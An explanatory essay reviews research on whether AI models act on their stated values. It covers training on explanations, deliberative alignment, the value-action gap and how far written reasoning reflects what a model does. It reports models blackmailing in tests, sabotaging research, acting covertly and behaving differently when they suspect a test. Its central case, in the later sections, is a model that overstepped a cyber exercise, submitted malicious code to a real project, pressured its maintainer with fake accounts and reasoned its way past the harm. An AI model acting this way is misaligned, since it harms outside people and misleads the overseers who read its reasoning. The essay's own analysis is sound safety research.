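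Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better than others can work better than only showing it good actions, and that doing both seems to work best. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a user reads. They switched off the separate thinking that models can do before they reply, so these experiments don't show what happens when a developer trains that thinking directly.

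The explanations in the advice examples weren't records of why the model had given the advice, either. After the model drafted a response, Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. So the explanations that helped most were heavily edited. Summers thought that Nora, who gave out of fear but later credited herself with a principle, might come to act on that principle. Something similar seems possible for models, though training adjusts the network directly and doesn't depend on the model caring about consistency. These results also fit quite well with Jefferson's view that the quality of a reason matters more than whether it is true about the past.

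However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons, because rewriting a response may improve the advice as well as the argument for it. In one of the better temptation examples, the AI refuses to falsify performance data, and it also plans to finish its urgent work, object openly to being judged unfairly and go through the proper channels. A model trained on this example might have learned this better way of handling the problem even without the ethical discussion.

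Changes other than explaining reasons can also help. In another experiment, the researchers took ordinary training conversations about harmful requests and added varied background instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. These additions contained no new moral argument, but the model's resistance to temptation improved at a slightly faster rate, and the difference was significant. Some of what looks like moral understanding may come from practising in more varied settings.

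### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

Anthropic also trained models on documents about its constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories describe how the characters make decisions as well as what they do. In one set of experiments, training on a large collection of these documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

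Kutasov and colleagues found that, among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions about values better and to do better on the blackmail test. This is some evidence against the concern that a model might learn to recite a constitution without following it.

But after this training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference persisted when the training included good examples of answers that followed the constitution, and the researchers found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. They take it to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it has been learning about. Similarly, a trainee nurse can describe what a good nurse believes and then say that she believes something else.

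In a related result, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage cancer research in a test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If Ines calls her pharmacy assistant Rosie, she shouldn't assume it will behave as it did in tests under the name Claude. That model lacked the newer training, so the problem may be smaller now, but it is easy enough to rerun the tests under the name customers will see.

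Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of misconduct, mostly in small and medium-sized models, and that other developers may get different results. They don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't think good explanations would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

### Reasoning about rules before answering

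*Deliberative Alignment*, by Melody Guan and colleagues (December 2024), describes OpenAI's attempt to make reasoning about rules part of how a model answers. The researchers gave a model requests together with the relevant safety policy and had it reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which could also see the policy, picked the best results. The researchers then removed the policy from the requests and trained the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them.

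OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets higher scores for better responses. The second model scored the answers without seeing the reasoning, because a model rewarded for admirable reasoning may learn to write it regardless of how it then acts. The resulting o1 models refused more disguised harmful requests than the older GPT-4o and fewer harmless requests.

In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research applied the method to deception. They trained two models to go through a set of principles against covert action before acting. In tests, the training reduced the rate of covert action in one of them, o3, from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that treating a task as a possible test itself reduced covert behaviour. The improvement may therefore be smaller when the model treats its task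 as real.

Both projects suggest that a model can use written principles to act better, but they don't show that it has to consult them every time. Training also rewarded the models for following the rules, and a model that has learned a rule well may follow it without stating it, much as an experienced pharmacist checks a dose without reciting the regulations.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public, formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

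The new version has five values. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. This is unrelated to faithful reasoning. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the other four. Models should minimise harm, which includes respecting firm safety limits, and be honest, including about what they are unsure of. They should also strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and show care by considering the circumstances of everyone affected.

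All of these values, except perhaps faithfulness to the daughter's intent, count against helping to drug her father in secret. Almost any decent set of values gives the same answer, so the case is a poor one for teaching judgement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the document itself in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), where he argues that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder question for the pharmacy would be whether a daughter should tell her father, who has dementia and keeps asking for his wife, that his wife died last year.

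OpenAI accepts that its current models don't fully reflect the updated Model Spec and is exploring ways to train them to internalise its principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Ines can read the Model Spec to learn what OpenAI is aiming for, but she needs other evidence of how a model behaves.

### Whether reasoning brings advice closer to stated values

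If explaining its values first helps a model act on them, its behaviour should match its stated values better when it reasons first. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, using requests for advice about everyday dilemmas. For each request, a model rated each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, as something the advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. In separate runs, it replied either at once or after four steps of reasoning. An AI judge then decided which values each reply encouraged or discouraged.

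The table shows how well the replies to 500 requests matched the values the models had stated. A perfect match scores 1.

| Model | Replying at once | Reasoning first | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Reasoning first lowered the match between values and behaviour in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring behaviour into line with the model's values. The differences are small, but too large to attribute to chance. Gemini-3-Flash, the most recent of the four models, improved slightly. The other three were GPT-4o, which is now old, and very small Llama and Qwen models, so the results are a poor guide to what reasoning does in today's best models.

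The test also measures consistency rather than goodness. Suppose a student asks whether to visit a sick friend or revise for an exam, and a model first answers that the advice should encourage achievement. Its reasoning then turns to the friend's loneliness, and it recommends the visit. Its score goes down, although its advice has probably improved. Huckleberry Finn would also have scored badly for protecting Jim, because he believed he should turn him in.

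One pattern in GPT-4o's reasoning could be this sort of improvement. The model often brought up power, achievement and stimulation while reasoning but took no stance on them in its reply. Security and universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people, appeared in the reply more often. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training has taught the model to favour socially acceptable answers. They may be right, but a thoughtful friend would also consider what you stand to gain and then leave it out of her advice.

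The researchers also tried correcting mismatches, and found that revising the finished reply brought it closer to the target values more reliably than revising the reasoning behind it. This favours checking what a model is about to say or do over relying on good reasoning to produce it. However, the revising system used the same AI judge to find mismatches that the researchers had built to score replies, so it was partly optimising for that judge's scores. The judge agreed with human raters reasonably well, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

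### Reminding models of their values

Developers could also remind a model of what it has said it values. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had language models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and used the answers to rank each model's values. The models then made choices in detailed dilemmas, with or without their own ranking at the start of the prompt. The reminder made a few models slightly more consistent with their rankings but made many others, including the Claude models, less consistent.

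A list of 16 ranked values may just be hard for models to apply. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which reminders helped much more with three values than with six. A ranking also includes no reasons. It puts truthfulness above privacy but doesn't specify when a doctor should keep a patient's secret. This result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that training on explanations helps.

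The study also shows that the value-action gap depends on how researchers ask about values. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick one value from each pair, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.2 with its choices in the dilemmas. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when it could also answer "depends" or "equal". So some of the gap came from making the model state preferences it didn't clearly have, just as some people in the Swedish survey may have marked an 8 only because they had to mark something.

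But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Several models declined so often that few clear choices were left to compare, so we can learn little from this result about whether they act on their values. It does suggest that many models have no fixed ranking of values, in which case telling them to "act on your values" would not help.

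### A gap that people have too

People's stated values are also a weak guide to their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models and 47 Americans fill in a standard questionnaire about their values, then choose between courses of action in situations from Reddit posts about work, money, study, relationships and ethics. Two language models had written the options, each meant to express a particular value.

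The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The difference means little, since the comparison covers only ten values and all the models chose almost identically. The people varied far more, and some pairs had nearly opposite priorities. Because the two figures are close, it is hard to argue that a value-action gap alone shows that a model has no real values without saying the same of the people.

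However, neither group had to act on its answers. A woman who picks "lend your brother the money" for a stranger on Reddit doesn't lend any money herself. The study compares two kinds of answer, and either could differ more from real conduct than they differ from each other.

The models generally understood what each value involves. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked which option best expressed it, four models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did somewhat worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. The drop was largest for Gemini, at 3.9% on average. For a model, choosing as an honest person would is evidently a slightly different task from identifying the honest option.

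### Objecting and doing it anyway

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models simulated office tools, such as one for filtering job applications, and asked them to do things that were clearly wrong, like removing all the women from a list of candidates. In half of the trials, the models also had instructions to evaluate requests carefully, refuse unethical ones and explain why.

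With these instructions, models carried out the harmful request in 2.76% of trials, compared with 13.64% without them. This is a large effect for a few sentences, but the instructions told models to refuse as well as to think, so the comparison doesn't show how much the thinking helped. The protection also varied by language. With the ethical instructions in place, Llama-3.1-8B carried out the harmful request in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi ones. An AI model had translated the requests, and nobody systematically checked all the translations, but translation errors are unlikely to explain a difference that big.

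Sometimes a model objected to a request and carried it out anyway. This happened in 8.57% of the cases where a model made substantial use of a tool, or under 1% of all trials. The true figure may be lower, because one of the researchers checked a small sample of the cases that the AI judge had put in this category and found that only about two-thirds belonged there.

A person who objects to a request and carries it out anyway shows ordinary akrasia, acting against their own better judgement, which is the reverse of Huck's case. A model may or may not have a judgement of its own to act against, but its objection doesn't help the applicants if it carries out the request anyway. Someone who read only the reply would think the model had protected the applicants, so Bonás and colleagues scored what the models did with the tools.

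### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers and outside investigators read it to find out why a model did something. The value of this reasoning as evidence depends on how accurately it reflects what caused the action.

One common test is to change something that affects the answer and see whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the right answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The exact figures may not hold for newer models.

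The rest of an explanation can be true even if it leaves out an influence. The data analysts who sided with their AI agent mostly didn't mention the agent, but the arguments they gave may still have convinced them. But for someone monitoring a model, the omitted influence may be the important one. If Ines's model recommends a brand because its name appeared first on the page, she won't learn that from a sensible paragraph about side effects.

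Reasoning is even harder to interpret when it includes a false claim that would excuse the act if it were true. The clearest recent example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

### A model that knew better when asked

In July 2026, UK AISI tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network, with internet access available. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its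 reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise.

If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before the attack, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

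With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The attack was wrong because it targeted a real person who had no part in the exercise. Telling the model this changed its answers but apparently not its behaviour, whereas forbidding the attack usually stopped it. By Arpaly's standard, a model that holds back only because of the prohibition isn't responding to what makes the attack wrong. It is more like the trader who is honest only where the rules are enforced. Relying on prohibitions also requires someone to think of each rule in advance.

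Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

The models may have given better answers because the question made them consider something they otherwise ignored. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm. If inattention is the problem, having a model answer the question just before it acts might help, much as Batson's mirror seemed to make people fairer. The researchers collected answers and actions in separate runs, so their results don't show whether a model would still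 attack just after calling the attack harmful.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's problem went beyond inattention and describe it as "motivated reasoning". The model often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Less capable Claude models gave fewer bad arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain Mythos 5's. All the clearly bad arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

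That last point is weaker than it looks. The maintainer was real, so even a merely careless reasoner's visible mistakes would mostly favour the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Better evidence is that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task, though it had found nothing to support this. A businesswoman with a failing firm may likewise grow surer of its recovery with each loan she takes out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training that rewards finishing tasks may be responsible, but they had no access to the training details and call their evidence indirect.

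Anthropic had already seen something similar. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems after a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, which partly excuses them. But Anthropic found that in one case, Mythos 5 kept writing that it believed this despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

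Explanations like these can mislead the people who read them. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged the behaviour in its incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Nora's friend likewise saw no reason to question her explanation, because it sounded decent.

Still, the investigators say they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning. It also revealed differences that behaviour alone would hide. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target. But Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that doing so would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If these explanations are even roughly faithful, GPT-5.5 might have tried if the obstacles had been removed, which makes its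 clean record less reassuring.

Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of these scenarios. Anthropic says it has trained every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, so Mythos 5 was presumably trained on explanations of why some acts are better than others. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, training on ordinary conversations carried over to situations where the model had to act. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Both could be true, since passing up one obvious chance to misbehave is easier than staying within limits through hours of failed attempts.

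Later Claude models did much better. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of the scenarios, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to write that they might be in an alignment test, which it did in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models took the situation to be real.
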